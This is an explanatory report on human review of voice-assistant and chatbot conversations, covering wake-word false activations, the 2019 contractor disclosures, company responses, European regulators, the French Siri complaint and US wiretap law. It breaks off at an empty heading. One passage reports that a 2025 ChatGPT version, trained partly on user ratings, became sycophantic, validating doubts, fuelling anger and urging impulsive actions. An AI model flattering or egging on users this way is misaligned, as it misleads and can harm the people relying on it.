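# Human review of voice-assistant and chatbot conversations: privacy, consent and data-protection law

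## Why people read what users tell assistants

The companies that run voice assistants such as Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, pay people to listen to or read some of what users say. This is called human review, whether those people are employees or work for a contractor. Reviewers who transcribe, label or score interactions to improve the assistant are called graders. Press reports made the practice widely known in 2019, when it involved voice recordings, and it now extends to chatbot conversations. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five providers keep the ability to have people read consumers' conversations.

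### The path of one request

Siri's software sometimes put ordinary requests in the wrong category. *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant* (Chen, Sagar and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Apple researchers on choosing requests for people to label, gives the example "What day is Brooklyn Nine-Nine on", which belonged under television.

A voice assistant's microphone is on before anyone addresses it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, described the technical steps in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). Until the device detects its wake-up phrase, it holds a few seconds of sound in a buffer and transmits nothing. Software on the device scores how likely it is that someone spoke the phrase, and the device starts transmitting if the score is above a set threshold. Developers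 tend to set that threshold low, so that the assistant rarely misses a genuine call, and to run a stricter check on the server. This causes some accidental activations, in which the assistant starts recording although nobody meant to address it. The server can reject these recordings only after the device has sent them.

If both checks pass, the server converts the speech to text, another program identifies what the user wants, and the assistant replies. A question typed to a chatbot needs no microphone, but the chatbot may collect much more than the text. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists uploaded files, photos, shared screens, general location and data from connected apps among what Gemini collects.

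After an exchange ends, a record of it stays on the provider's servers. Apple explained in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) that it stored Siri data under a random identifier for the device, instead of the owner's Apple ID, and separated the data from that identifier after six months. Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user changes the setting.

People review few of these records. Apple said it graded less than 0.2 percent of Siri requests. A provider can choose requests at random, but Chen and colleagues looked for ones similar to known errors. They collected these errors from bug reports, testers, and the behaviour of users who stopped a song early or gave up and opened the app by hand. They then searched a pool of unlabelled requests for those that the software represented most similarly. For the Brooklyn Nine-Nine question, the search found "What day is Easter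 on" and "When is election day", and annotators gave each its correct category. Annotators can therefore read a request that the assistant handled correctly because it resembles another user's request that the assistant got wrong.

Providers remove account details from a conversation before a reviewer sees it. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside contractors, and Anthropic, in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, promises to unlink them from the user ID before any review. Users may also reveal personal information in the conversation itself, so Anthropic also promises to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI runs the text through a model that strips personal information. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI concedes this filter makes mistakes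 and can miss uncommon identifiers.

The material reviewers see varies widely. In 2019, a Siri grader had a short recording, the machine's transcript of it, and questions such as whether the user had meant to wake Siri, whether the transcript was correct, and whether the response was appropriate. A ChatGPT reviewer has far more. Drawing on leaked documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that contractors may read whole conversations, rating and criticising the chatbot's replies. They see no username, but above the prompt they see a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user. According to Constantin, this sometimes includes earlier uses of the chatbot and a hint of where the person lives.

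Graders produce a category, a corrected transcript, a rating or, in Gemini's case, a better answer than the one the user got. The company adds this to the data it uses to train or test the next version. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original, because it says the reviewed copy is no longer connected to the account. Removing that connection hides the user's identity from the reviewer, but it also prevents the user from deleting the copy. Anthropic keeps de-identified chats from users who allow training for up to five years, according to *How long do you store my data?*

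### What software cannot score by itself

Speech recognition has an obvious need for people, because nobody can count a machine's mistakes without knowing what the speaker said. The standard measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the machine replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in a reference transcript made by a person. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) cites estimates that transcribing a recording takes people four to ten times its length, which explains why companies would like to avoid doing it.

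Software cannot yet judge the accuracy of transcripts entirely without human help. A speech recogniser produces a confidence score, but *Read What You Hear* (2026), a paper on judging transcripts without a reference, notes that such scores are often badly calibrated and too high. Other researchers train a second model to predict the error rate. The method in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) needs only a small amount of training data, but it still needs some examples with known errors.

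Harrington and colleagues show the errors that can remain in an automatic transcript when nobody checks it. They ran a current open-source speech recogniser on recordings of thirteen young British men with regional accents, made in a quiet room with good microphones. About 10 percent of the transcript was wrong, compared with an average of around 4.4 percent for the best systems on a public leaderboard. The gap is larger than these figures suggest, because the team counted a garbled phrase as one error where the usual method might count three. The researchers could not make out the words in 69 places. The recogniser produced text for 57 of these and left out the rest without marking the gaps.

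Even a correctly calculated word error rate is a poor measure of harm. If "I was at home" is transcribed as "I was home" or as "I was not at home", the error rate is 25 percent either way. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) compared several such metrics with human judgements in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* and found that word error rate agreed with people least. Human listeners are also an imperfect standard. Harrington and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing an existing transcript changed what listeners believed they heard, and a Siri grader had the machine's transcript available while working.

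Logs do not reliably show whether an assistant's answer helped the user. The trade site Voicebot noted in *Yes, Humans Behind Alexa and Other Voice Assistants are Listening* (2019) that an Alexa log without errors does not mean the user got what they wanted. Chatbots ask users to rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but people like being agreed with, so their ratings reward it. OpenAI discovered this problem in April 2025, after it had added the ratings to the signals that steer training. By its own account, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the change weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version of ChatGPT validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it after three days. The tasks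 Cox found in the contractors' documents included making ChatGPT less sycophantic.

Classifiers, the programs that sort requests into categories, need examples that someone has already sorted correctly. One classifier might separate requests about television from requests about dates, and another a novelist's question about poison from a poisoner's. In *Active Learning for New Domains in Natural Language Understanding* (2018), Peshterliev, Kearney and colleagues on Amazon's Alexa team wrote that made-up and crowdsourced requests limit performance because people's real requests differ from what designers anticipate. In a simulation, they drew some 36,000 requests at random from a pool of about 30 million, and fewer than 2,000 concerned the three subjects the team wanted to improve. When a group of classifiers picked the requests instead, errors were 6.6 to 9 percent lower than with random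 sampling, for the same amount of human labelling.

Selecting requests better can also reduce the number that people must read. To collect 10,000 usable examples, Apple's annotators had to label 12,800 requests chosen by Chen and colleagues' method, compared with 18,700 chosen by a rival method that picked the requests the software was least sure about.

These reasons justify reviewing people's conversations without their knowledge less than the companies' defenders tended to suggest in 2019. Richard Ford, a security scientist whom Newcomb (2019) interviewed for *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I*, argued that the best training data includes barking dogs and people changing their minds. He also said that Amazon could pay people to share their recordings willingly, though he doubted that this would yield data as realistic. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes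 a growing use of synthetic data, mostly as a supplement. The studies from Apple and Amazon make a good case that assistants improve faster when people label real requests, but they did not test whether requests from willing volunteers would have worked as well. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because Apple withheld the data on privacy grounds.

### Three purposes

Grading is only one reason providers read conversations. OpenAI lists four for ChatGPT: investigating abuse or a security incident, providing support and fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving the model (unless the user has opted out). Apart from support, which often begins with the user asking for help, these purposes each raise different questions.

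Improvement review is human review meant to improve the assistant's answers or speech recognition. All the grading described above is of this kind. The provider selects conversations for its own benefit and that of future users, and the people who had those conversations get no particular benefit. This is also the kind of review that providers let users switch off.

Safety review is human review meant to detect or investigate misuse, danger to people or harmful behaviour by the assistant. It often begins when software flags a conversation, and users cannot decline it in the same way as improvement review. Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting keeps future chats out of improvement review, but Google still uses them, with the help of human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public.

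Police or courts may also order a provider to disclose conversations, in which case the people reading them are outside the company. What the provider can hand over depends on what it has kept for its own purposes. The EDPB noted in 2021 that law-enforcement authorities inside and outside the EU had already shown an interest in voice-assistant recordings.

In practice these purposes overlap. Anthropic reserves the right to improve its internal safety models with conversations that its safety classifiers flag, which serves both safety and improvement. A grader checking transcripts may also come across what sounds like a crime, and Voicebot asked in 2019 what a company is obliged to do in that case.

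### The legal vocabulary

Europe has the most detailed rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A chat without a name on it is still personal data if its contents could reveal who wrote it. Voice recordings are especially hard to make anonymous because both the words and the voice can identify the speaker.

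A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A company that hires an outside firm to grade conversations is normally the controller, and the firm is its processor. The controller has the main duties towards users, including the duty to inform them.

Every use of personal data needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. These are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests allow necessary processing without consent, unless the person's own interests override them. The basis that covers answering a request does not automatically cover having a contractor read it afterwards.

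Special-category data cover health, sex life, religion, politics and similar matters. Article 9 prohibits their use unless a specific exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A spoken request to move a medical appointment may count as health data even if it doesn't mention a diagnosis.

A data protection authority is the public regulator that enforces data-protection law in a country or region. It can investigate a company, fine it and order it to stop a practice.

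The United States has no general federal privacy law, although some states, including California, have broad privacy statutes. US disputes over human review mainly involve wiretap law, which restricts intercepting and recording communications; consumer-protection law, which forbids deceiving customers; and a separate federal law on children's privacy.

The GDPR also requires controllers to use no more personal data than a purpose needs. The EDPB interprets this to mean that reviewers should receive only strictly necessary data, with identifying details replaced, and that their contracts should forbid them from trying to identify users. It also wants users to be able to refuse manual review separately from other uses of their data. These limits conflict with the needs of anyone measuring an assistant's performance. Targeted selection may be better for training a classifier, but only a random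 sample of everything users say shows how often the assistant fails, and for whom. Each refusal and each deleted detail makes the results less reliable. If speakers with regional accents opted out more often than others, the measured error rate would fall even though the assistant served them as badly as before, and the graded sample would not reveal this.

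## What the 2019 disclosures showed about voice recordings

Between April and August 2019, journalists revealed that people were listening to recordings from Amazon, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Facebook. Most of their sources were reviewers, and two newsrooms also obtained recordings. All five companies confirmed the practice. A commenter in the forum thread *Microsoft contractors are listening to select Skype calls and Cortana recordings* recalled that La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, had already told the story of a former contractor on Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, in May 2018.

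### What the reviewers heard

The disclosures began on 10 April with Bloomberg's *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*. According to the summary in Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*, thousands of Amazon employees and contractors did this work, in places from Boston to Costa Rica, India and Romania. They worked nine-hour shifts, and two of them said a reviewer might get through 1,000 clips in each, or about one every half minute.

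Some clips were embarrassing, such as a woman singing in the shower. Two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania who asked for guidance were told only that it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. Reviewers shared clips in internal chat rooms to get help with a muddled word or because a clip was funny. Each clip came with an account number, the user's first name and the device's serial number. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that some team members could also see users' coordinates and look up their homes with mapping software, as Price (2019) noted on infoDOCKET. Amazon's terms and conditions had not mentioned manual review, according to Business Standard.

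In July 2019, VRT NWS, the news service of Belgium's Dutch-language public broadcaster, published *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, a report on Google Assistant. Its reporters listened to more than a thousand recordings, and a worker at a Google subcontractor showed them the reviewers' system. About a dozen people handled the Dutch-language clips. They corrected a machine transcript, noted whether the voice was a man's, a woman's or a child's, and transcribed every cough.

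In 153 of the recordings, nobody had said "OK Google". These included bedroom conversations, family rows, and work calls full of private information. They made up as much as 15 percent of what VRT heard, but that figure can't be applied to Google Assistant as a whole because the clips weren't a random sample of everything users said. VRT's sources said reviewers received commands the software had struggled with, which may well over-represent talk not meant for the assistant.

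Google had replaced each user's name with a serial number, but the reporters used addresses mentioned in the recordings to find some of the speakers, and played the recordings to them. One couple recognised the voices of their son and grandchild. Reviewers could discover identities without trying, because they looked up unfamiliar names and addresses on Google or Facebook to spell them correctly. One reviewer had heard a woman clearly in distress, and VRT's sources knew of no clear guidelines for such a case. Google disclosed in its terms that it stored users' recordings, but not that people might listen to them. In a video, its Dutch branch had assured customers that nobody was eavesdropping.

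On 26 July the Guardian published an account by a contractor who graded Siri. The contractor described recordings of doctors talking to patients, business deals, apparent drug deals and people having sex. Many of the most sensitive recordings came from accidental activations, especially on the Apple Watch and the HomePod, Apple's smart speaker. The watch turned Siri on when it detected a raised wrist followed by speech, and could record for 30 seconds. Location, contact details and app data accompanied the recordings so graders could check whether Siri had carried out a request. Graders could report an accidental activation as a technical problem, but had no procedure for dealing with what it had recorded.

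This report relies on one anonymous person, and no rate can be calculated from that person's phrase "countless instances". But Apple did not deny the substance of the report. It had told users that it used Siri data to help the assistant understand them better, but had not explained that people listened to recordings. Amazon and Google let users opt out of some uses of their recordings, while Apple's customers could only turn Siri off.

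The August reports concerned conversations between people as well as commands to a machine. Skype Translator translated calls in near real time, and Motherboard obtained recordings of its users talking to partners and relatives about their weight or their relationships. The clips usually lasted five to ten seconds. A contractor chose the best of several machine translations or wrote a new one. Contractors also listened to Cortana commands, some of which contained full addresses, and some contractors worked from home. Microsoft said in its FAQ that it analysed sentences and transcripts to improve the service, but did not mention human listeners. According to Sophos, one former contractor had worked from home in Beijing, using a login that the company had emailed to him in plain text and a password shared by everyone hired in the same year as him. Morris (2019) reported in *Microsoft Listened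 to Xbox Players, Including Children, Contractors Say* that contractors had also heard people, including children, through Kinect, a microphone and camera accessory for the Xbox games console.

Facebook paid hundreds of contractors to transcribe voice chats from its Messenger app. Frier's *Facebook Stops Recording Users' Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns* (2019) reported that Facebook did not tell the contractors where the audio came from or why it wanted the transcripts, and that some of them thought the work was unethical. Facebook replied that the users had chosen to have their chats transcribed and that contractors were checking the software's accuracy. Its data policy mentioned automatic processing and unnamed "vendors and service providers", but not people listening. The feature was off by default, but SiliconANGLE's *Facebook has been listening to and transcribing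 Messenger voice chats* (2019) pointed out that one participant could turn it on without the other's consent.

### How well the companies' defence holds up

Google gave the fullest defence of human review, in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data*. Its strongest argument was that its assistant had to work in many languages, accents and dialects, and only people who knew them could tell whether it had interpreted speech correctly. Google added that its experts reviewed about 0.2 percent of audio snippets, that these were not linked to accounts, and that it told reviewers not to transcribe background conversations. It blamed the Dutch leak on a reviewer who had broken its security rules. Apple similarly cited secure facilities and confidentiality obligations, and Microsoft cited nondisclosure agreements and the removal of identifying details.

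A sample of 0.2 percent is small when one considers a single recording, but less so when one considers a single user. If Google chose clips at random, the chance that a reviewer heard at least one of a user's n requests was

P = 1 − 0.998ⁿ

Someone who made one request a day would have had a 52 percent chance of having at least one recording reviewed over a year. Someone who made ten a day would have had about seven reviewed on average, and almost certainly at least one. The companies' percentages accurately described the share of recordings reviewed, but most users probably wanted to know whether anyone had listened to any of theirs.

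The claim about identity is weaker. Amazon said that reviewers had no "direct access" to information identifying the person or account, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon employees may be listening to your recorded Alexa conversations*. This is hard to reconcile with the first names and account numbers that Bloomberg described, unless "direct" is read very narrowly. Google did remove the account name, but VRT still found people, so removing the name was not enough, although VRT's exercise does not show what share of speakers a reviewer could identify. An instruction to leave background talk out of the transcript also does not protect anyone from being overheard, because a reviewer has to listen to a conversation to recognise it as background.

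### How often speakers record by accident

None of these arguments applies well to accidental activations, because the people recorded had not asked the assistant for anything. In 2020, two research teams published measurements of how often such activations occur.

For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) first reverse-engineered the software of an Amazon Echo. The speaker lights up and starts sending sound to Amazon if it scores a possible wake word above 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. While it is playing music or in a call, 0.43 is enough. The software classes a score between 0.1 and the threshold as a near miss and sends nothing. If the speaker sends a recording and Amazon's server rejects it, the speaker stops within a second or two, but by then it has uploaded at least that much sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word.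 If the server also accepts the false wake word, the upload can easily last ten seconds or more.

The team then put eleven smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and fixed light sensors over their indicator lights. They played 24 hours of audio from each of thirteen English-language sources, including *The Simpsons*, evening news broadcasts and recordings of dinner parties. They played everything twice and replayed each suspected trigger ten times. Two people checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for Alexa.

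| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 13 days of audio | Example of a sound that caused one |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 100 | "a lesson" |
| Computer (Amazon) | 80 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 67 | a ringing phone |
| Echo (Amazon) | 43 | "Eddard" |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 9 | "a city" |

For most wake words, the server also accepted about half of these false triggers. Microsoft's server rejected nearly all of Cortana's, accepting only eight. Six hours of environmental noise triggered nothing. This gives little support to the Siri contractor's remark that the sound of a zip often set off the assistant, although the team tested a HomePod, not a watch.

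Schönherr and colleagues also tried to predict which words would cause trouble. They compared each word's pronunciation with that of the wake word, using a formula built like the word error rate but counting speech sounds instead of words:

L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

Here S, D, I and N count sounds, and s, d and i are weights. A low score means that two words sound alike. The weights that best matched the speakers' behaviour were 1.46 for a replaced sound, 1.30 for a dropped one and 0.24 for an inserted one, so extra sounds do little to prevent a false trigger if the wake word's sounds are present. When the team tested 50,000 English words in synthetic voices, 32 of the 100 closest to "Computer" set off the speaker. Phrases from the dinner-party transcripts also set off speakers, including "my cereal" for "Hey Siri" and "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon". The team recommended two-word wake phrases.

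In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of twelve Netflix series to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera recorded when the speakers lit up, and the team compared this with network traffic and with the activity logs that Amazon and Google show their users. The highest rate for a single series was 0.95 accidental activations an hour, from an Echo Dot listening for the word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. Over all twelve series in the American tests, a Cortana speaker had the most accidental activations, with 54 different ones, or one every two and a half hours. These figures replace preliminary ones that the team published before improving its analysis.

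The two studies' results for Apple differ sharply. The HomePod activated accidentally 51 times in the 134 hours that Dubois and colleagues played, a rate about thirteen times higher than the one in the table. The difference is probably due in part to how each team counted. Schönherr and colleagues kept only sounds that set off the speaker again when replayed, and they discarded words related to the wake word. Dubois and colleagues included activations that happened only once, and most of theirs recurred in fewer than a quarter of the tests. The stricter count is more useful to an engineer looking for a fault in the detector. The looser count is a better guide to privacy, because it makes no difference to a person whose conversation reached Apple's servers whether the same words would trigger the speaker again.

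Most of these activations were short. The HomePod's typically lasted about four seconds, but one in ten lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to record an address or a diagnosis. Spanish dialogue, strong accents and mumbling seemed to cause more accidental activations, so people whose speech differs from the speech the software was built for may face a greater risk of being recorded by accident, as well as worse transcription.

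Neither team found speakers recording constantly. The indicator light reliably showed when sound was leaving the device, except on a Xiaomi speaker, which appeared to upload near misses without lighting up. Amazon's and Google's logs matched the camera footage in more than 96 percent of cases. Television audio only approximates household conversation, though many homes have a television on near a smart speaker. Neither experiment could measure how many accidental recordings reached a reviewer.

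### What the companies changed

Apple suspended grading, its human review of Siri recordings, worldwide on 2 August 2019. Google had also stopped transcribing recordings, as Hamburg's data protection authority took action against the company. The Verge's *Amazon will let you opt out of human review of Alexa recordings* described Google's pause as limited to the EU, but Google wrote in September that it had paused the work globally. Facebook stopped its human review of recordings in early August.

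When Apple apologised on 28 August, it promised to resume grading only with users who opted in and to let only its own employees listen to the audio. It would stop keeping audio by default and would try to delete accidental recordings. Apple asked for permission on a separate screen when people set up the next version of its phone software, according to Thurrott's *Apple Now Lets Users Stop Sharing Voice Recordings for Siri Grading Program* (2019). iMore's *You have to disable Siri to prevent Apple from retaining transcripts* (2019) explained that Apple would still review machine transcripts and keep them for up to six months, even if a user did not opt in.

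Google also chose an opt-in. In *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*, it apologised and said it would exclude existing users from review unless they saw a notice that people might listen and then confirmed that they wanted their audio stored. It promised to delete most stored audio after a few months and to let users make their speakers less sensitive to the wake phrase, a control it released in April 2020.

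Amazon continued human review of recordings but gave users a clearer way to opt out. Its old setting let users exclude their recordings from work on new features, but The Verge noted that it did not exclude them from human review altogether. The new setting excluded them from human review, and Amazon added a notice that people might review recordings. Review was on by default, NDTV reported, so Amazon customers who never opened the settings were subject to audio review, unlike customers of Apple and Google who did the same.

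Microsoft was slower to change its practice. It confirmed on 15 August that employees and vendors might listen to Skype and Cortana audio, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft contractors reportedly listen to Skype phone sex calls* (2019). It later moved the review of Skype audio to secure sites.

The graders had less say in these changes than the users did. Apple's contractors in Ireland were at work when the suspension began. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Apple says its contractors will stop listening to users through Siri* reported that managers sent them home for the weekend, telling them that the grading system "was not working" and that nobody knew what would happen to their jobs. Apple then restricted audio grading to its own employees. For some of the contractors, this had been fairly good work. Siri reviewers told the Spanish newspaper El País that they had monthly salaries and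 could choose their hours, and that people doing nearly the same job for Google had much worse conditions, according to a translation in the blog post *Apple Contractors "Regularly Hear Confidential Details" on Siri Recordings* (2019).

### Voice settings since then

People still review Alexa recordings in 2026. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes the share reviewed as "extremely small", as Amazon did in 2019, and users can still turn off the use of their recordings to improve Amazon's services. Reviewers' tasks have broadened, however. They may correct "Boston" to "Austin" in a weather request, and they may also judge whether an answer about current events was accurate, appropriate and properly personalised.

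Users can also tell Amazon not to save recordings. Amazon then deletes the audio after processing the request, but keeps a transcript for 30 days, partly to improve its services. Some customers had a stronger option, "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", under which the speaker processed the audio itself and sent none of it to Amazon. Amazon withdrew this option on 28 March 2025 because Alexa's new generative features depend on Amazon's servers. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported that the option had worked on only three devices, in the United States and in English, and that fewer than 0.03 percent of customers used it. Amazon moved these customers to the setting that deletes recordings after processing, which also disabled voice ID, the feature that recognises who is speaking, according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending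 Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Audio from their accidental activations, which used to stay on the device, now goes to Amazon, which deletes it after processing.

Alexa+, the generative version of the assistant, also relies less on the wake word. When a customer joins, Amazon turns on a mode that accepts further requests without the wake word, so the 2020 measurements do not cover every way an Echo can now pick up talk meant for someone else. Unlike users of the older version, Alexa+ users cannot erase their history by voice and have to use the app or the website, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*.

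Google later said that it trains most of its speech recognition models on audio samples stored on its servers with users' "explicit consent". Its chatbot, Gemini, has a different default and stores data unless users switch storage off.

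## How regulators and courts responded to voice review

In 2019, Apple, Google and Amazon changed how they reviewed voice recordings, before any authority had decided whether the old practice was lawful. European regulators began examining that question within weeks of the press reports, and users in the United States began suing the same summer. The American cases against Apple and Google lasted more than six years and ended in settlements. French prosecutors did not confirm a criminal investigation of Siri until October 2025.

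### Hamburg's urgent procedure

National authorities enforce the GDPR, but a company active in several EU countries deals mainly with its lead authority, the regulator in the country where it has its main European establishment. That country is Ireland for Apple, Google and Facebook, and Luxembourg for Amazon. The lead authority investigates, sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, and tries to settle any disagreement with them before it orders changes or imposes a fine. This spares a company from answering the same questions in every country, but a German regulator that thinks an Irish-based company is breaking the law in Germany normally has to wait for the Irish regulator to act.

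Article 66 of the GDPR allows an authority that sees an urgent need to protect people's rights to adopt provisional measures immediately, without the usual consultation. These measures apply only in the authority's own territory and last at most three months. If the authority wants longer-lasting measures, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or a binding decision.

Clarip's *Hamburg DPA Tells Google to Stop Reviewing EU Voice Recordings* notes that Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, was responsible for Google within Germany, although Ireland was the company's lead authority. After the Belgian leak in July 2019, Caspar's office told Google that it intended to use Article 66 of the GDPR. Google replied on 26 July that it had already stopped the reviews, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to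 halt human review of voice AI recordings*. TechCrunch believed this was the first use of Article 66 since the GDPR took effect.

On 1 August the office opened an administrative procedure to stop review by Google's employees and contractors. MLex's *Google's smart speakers' GDPR compliance under investigation in Germany* (2019) reported the same day that Google had said it would suspend the work for three months. The Associated Press likewise wrote that Google had given Caspar an assurance covering the whole EU after he opened the proceedings.

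Accounts from the day itself agree that the Hamburg authority had opened a procedure aimed at prohibiting the reviews, and that Google promised to stop them before any prohibition was issued. Many outlets nevertheless reported an order, including The Local in *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that Google would comply with "the order". In its annual report, *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019*, the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) also wrote that it had prohibited the reviews for three months and that Google had complied. Probably Google's promise made a formal order unnecessary and the annual report shortened the account.

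Google could have challenged an order in court, and a judge might then have had to consider whether the reviews were lawful. Because Google made a promise instead, there was no order to appeal, but the promise applied across the EU, which an order from Hamburg could not have done.

If Google's reply of 26 July was accurate, Hamburg's regulator, HmbBfDI, did not cause the pause. It held Google to the pause for three months and said publicly that Google could resume only if users actively agreed to the storage of their audio and had been told about accidental activations and recordings they might not notice. The changes Google announced in September nearly met these conditions. But Apple had promised an opt-in on 28 August without facing a procedure in Hamburg, so bad publicity may have been enough to produce the same result.

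The Local reported that Caspar's office also invited Apple and Amazon to review their practices and warned that the devices put guests and other household members at risk as well as owners. The office could not require the companies to do so, and Amazon left human review on by default.

### Facebook's five Germans, and the silence of the lead authorities

White and Drozdiak (2019) reported in *Germany Is Investigating Facebook for Transcribing Users' Audio Messages* that Hamburg had begun a separate inquiry into Facebook's transcription of Messenger audio. The inquiry soon turned into a dispute over who was responsible. Facebook offered transcription to users in the United States and not to Europeans. But if a European sent an audio message to an American who had the feature, Facebook's software could transcribe it and a contractor could check the result.

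After the Hamburg and Irish authorities discussed who should handle the matter, Facebook's Irish subsidiary said it was not responsible for the feature. The American parent company replied that it had offered the feature only outside the EU, and that the GDPR did not apply to it in any case. It still drew up a list of affected people in each EU country, and counted five in Germany.

The figure comes from Facebook. Even if it is right, the answers left a gap in supervision, because the company within the lead authority's reach denied responsibility for the feature, while the company that ran it said the GDPR did not apply to it. That last claim was open to challenge, since the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. HmbBfDI wrote that other European authorities had also sent Facebook questions and that they planned a coordinated response.

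The lead authorities did less in public. Ireland asked Facebook for information about the transcription, according to CDRinfo. *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy* (Drozdiak and Turner, 2019) reported that regulators in Europe and the United States were examining all three companies. There is no known public decision by the Irish or Luxembourg authority on human review of voice recordings. This does not imply approval, because an authority may drop a matter after a company changes its practice, or may never open a formal inquiry. The European authorities agreed to write joint guidance on voice assistants, which the EDPB adopted in 2021.

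### The French complaint against Apple

The lead-authority system binds data protection authorities but not criminal prosecutors. In France, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights association, filed a complaint against Apple with the Paris prosecutor on 13 February 2025. In a statement that May, *Violation massive de données personnelles sensibles par Siri, l'assistant vocal d'Apple* (2025), the LDH said that a former employee of an Apple subcontractor had alerted it to practices that broke the GDPR and invaded people's privacy.

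That employee was Thomas Le Bonniec, who worked for Globe Technical Services in Ireland in 2019. According to a Politico report quoted in the blog post *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*, he listened to thousands of Siri recordings, some of them intimate or confidential, and said they could be used to identify users. Unlike the anonymous contractor in the Guardian's report, he has given his account under his own name, and investigators can question him.

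The complaint alleges invasion of privacy, unlawful processing of personal data and misleading commercial practice. It names no defendant, which French law allows when the complainant leaves it to investigators to establish who is responsible. These details come from *Plainte de la LDH auprès du parquet de Paris contre Apple*, a parliamentary question by the deputy Philippe Latombe. Latombe added that Le Bonniec had approached French and European data protection authorities since 2020 and that they had not followed up. If that is right, the criminal complaint came after the ordinary route through those authorities had failed.

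The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed an investigation on 6 October 2025 and said it had passed the case to the national office for combating cybercrime (Gizmochina, 2025). Le Bonniec wanted the investigators to find out how many recordings Apple had made since 2014 and where it kept them. Apple replied, in a statement quoted by SC Media, that it "has never used Siri data to create marketing profiles" and had never sold it. The statement addresses advertising but not Le Bonniec's accusation that people listened to recordings without the speakers' knowledge. Apple confirmed in 2019 that they had.

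Apple's better answer is the opt-in it introduced in autumn 2019. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that Apple may keep some samples for up to two years and that outside contractors may review them. The use of contractors is hard to reconcile with Apple's 2019 promise to let only its own employees listen. The opt-in also doesn't address what Le Bonniec heard before Apple introduced it.

LDH has also invited people who have used Siri since 2019 to come forward, so it can pursue their rights after the investigation ends. Politico has already described a French class action as under way. In the latest official statement on the criminal case, an answer to Latombe published on 3 February 2026, the government said the case was ongoing and declined to comment. As of late 2026, no charges or dismissal are publicly known.

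### How American law treats a recording

Without a general federal privacy law to invoke, American plaintiffs have had to fit human review into laws written for other purposes.

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting a private spoken conversation. It makes an exception if the person intercepting is a party to the conversation, or if one party has consented beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. It also prohibits using or disclosing a conversation that one knows was illegally intercepted. This last prohibition is the one mainly relevant to human review, because a contractor who later listens to a lawful recording does not make it a wiretap.

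California's penal code is stricter about consent. Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential communication unless all parties agree, although the recording must still be intentional. Plaintiffs usually add claims for breach of contract, if the company's privacy policy promised otherwise, and for intrusion upon seclusion, a civil wrong that covers highly offensive invasions of someone's private affairs.

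These rules treat a deliberate request very differently from an accidental activation. Someone who asks Alexa for the weather is talking to Amazon's service, so Amazon is a party to the exchange. If a dinner conversation sets off the speaker, nobody is talking to Amazon, and the company must show that somebody consented or that the recording was not intentional.

A company that sells millions of microphones, knowing that a predictable share of their recordings will be accidental, might be said to intend the system that produces those recordings, even though no engineer at Amazon or Apple wanted a particular dinner conversation. The recordings are harder to call accidental when the company keeps and reviews them after its software has recognised the mistake. The settlements with Apple and Google left the question of intention undecided, and the court in the Alexa case has so far left it for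 trial.

### Apple pays $95 million

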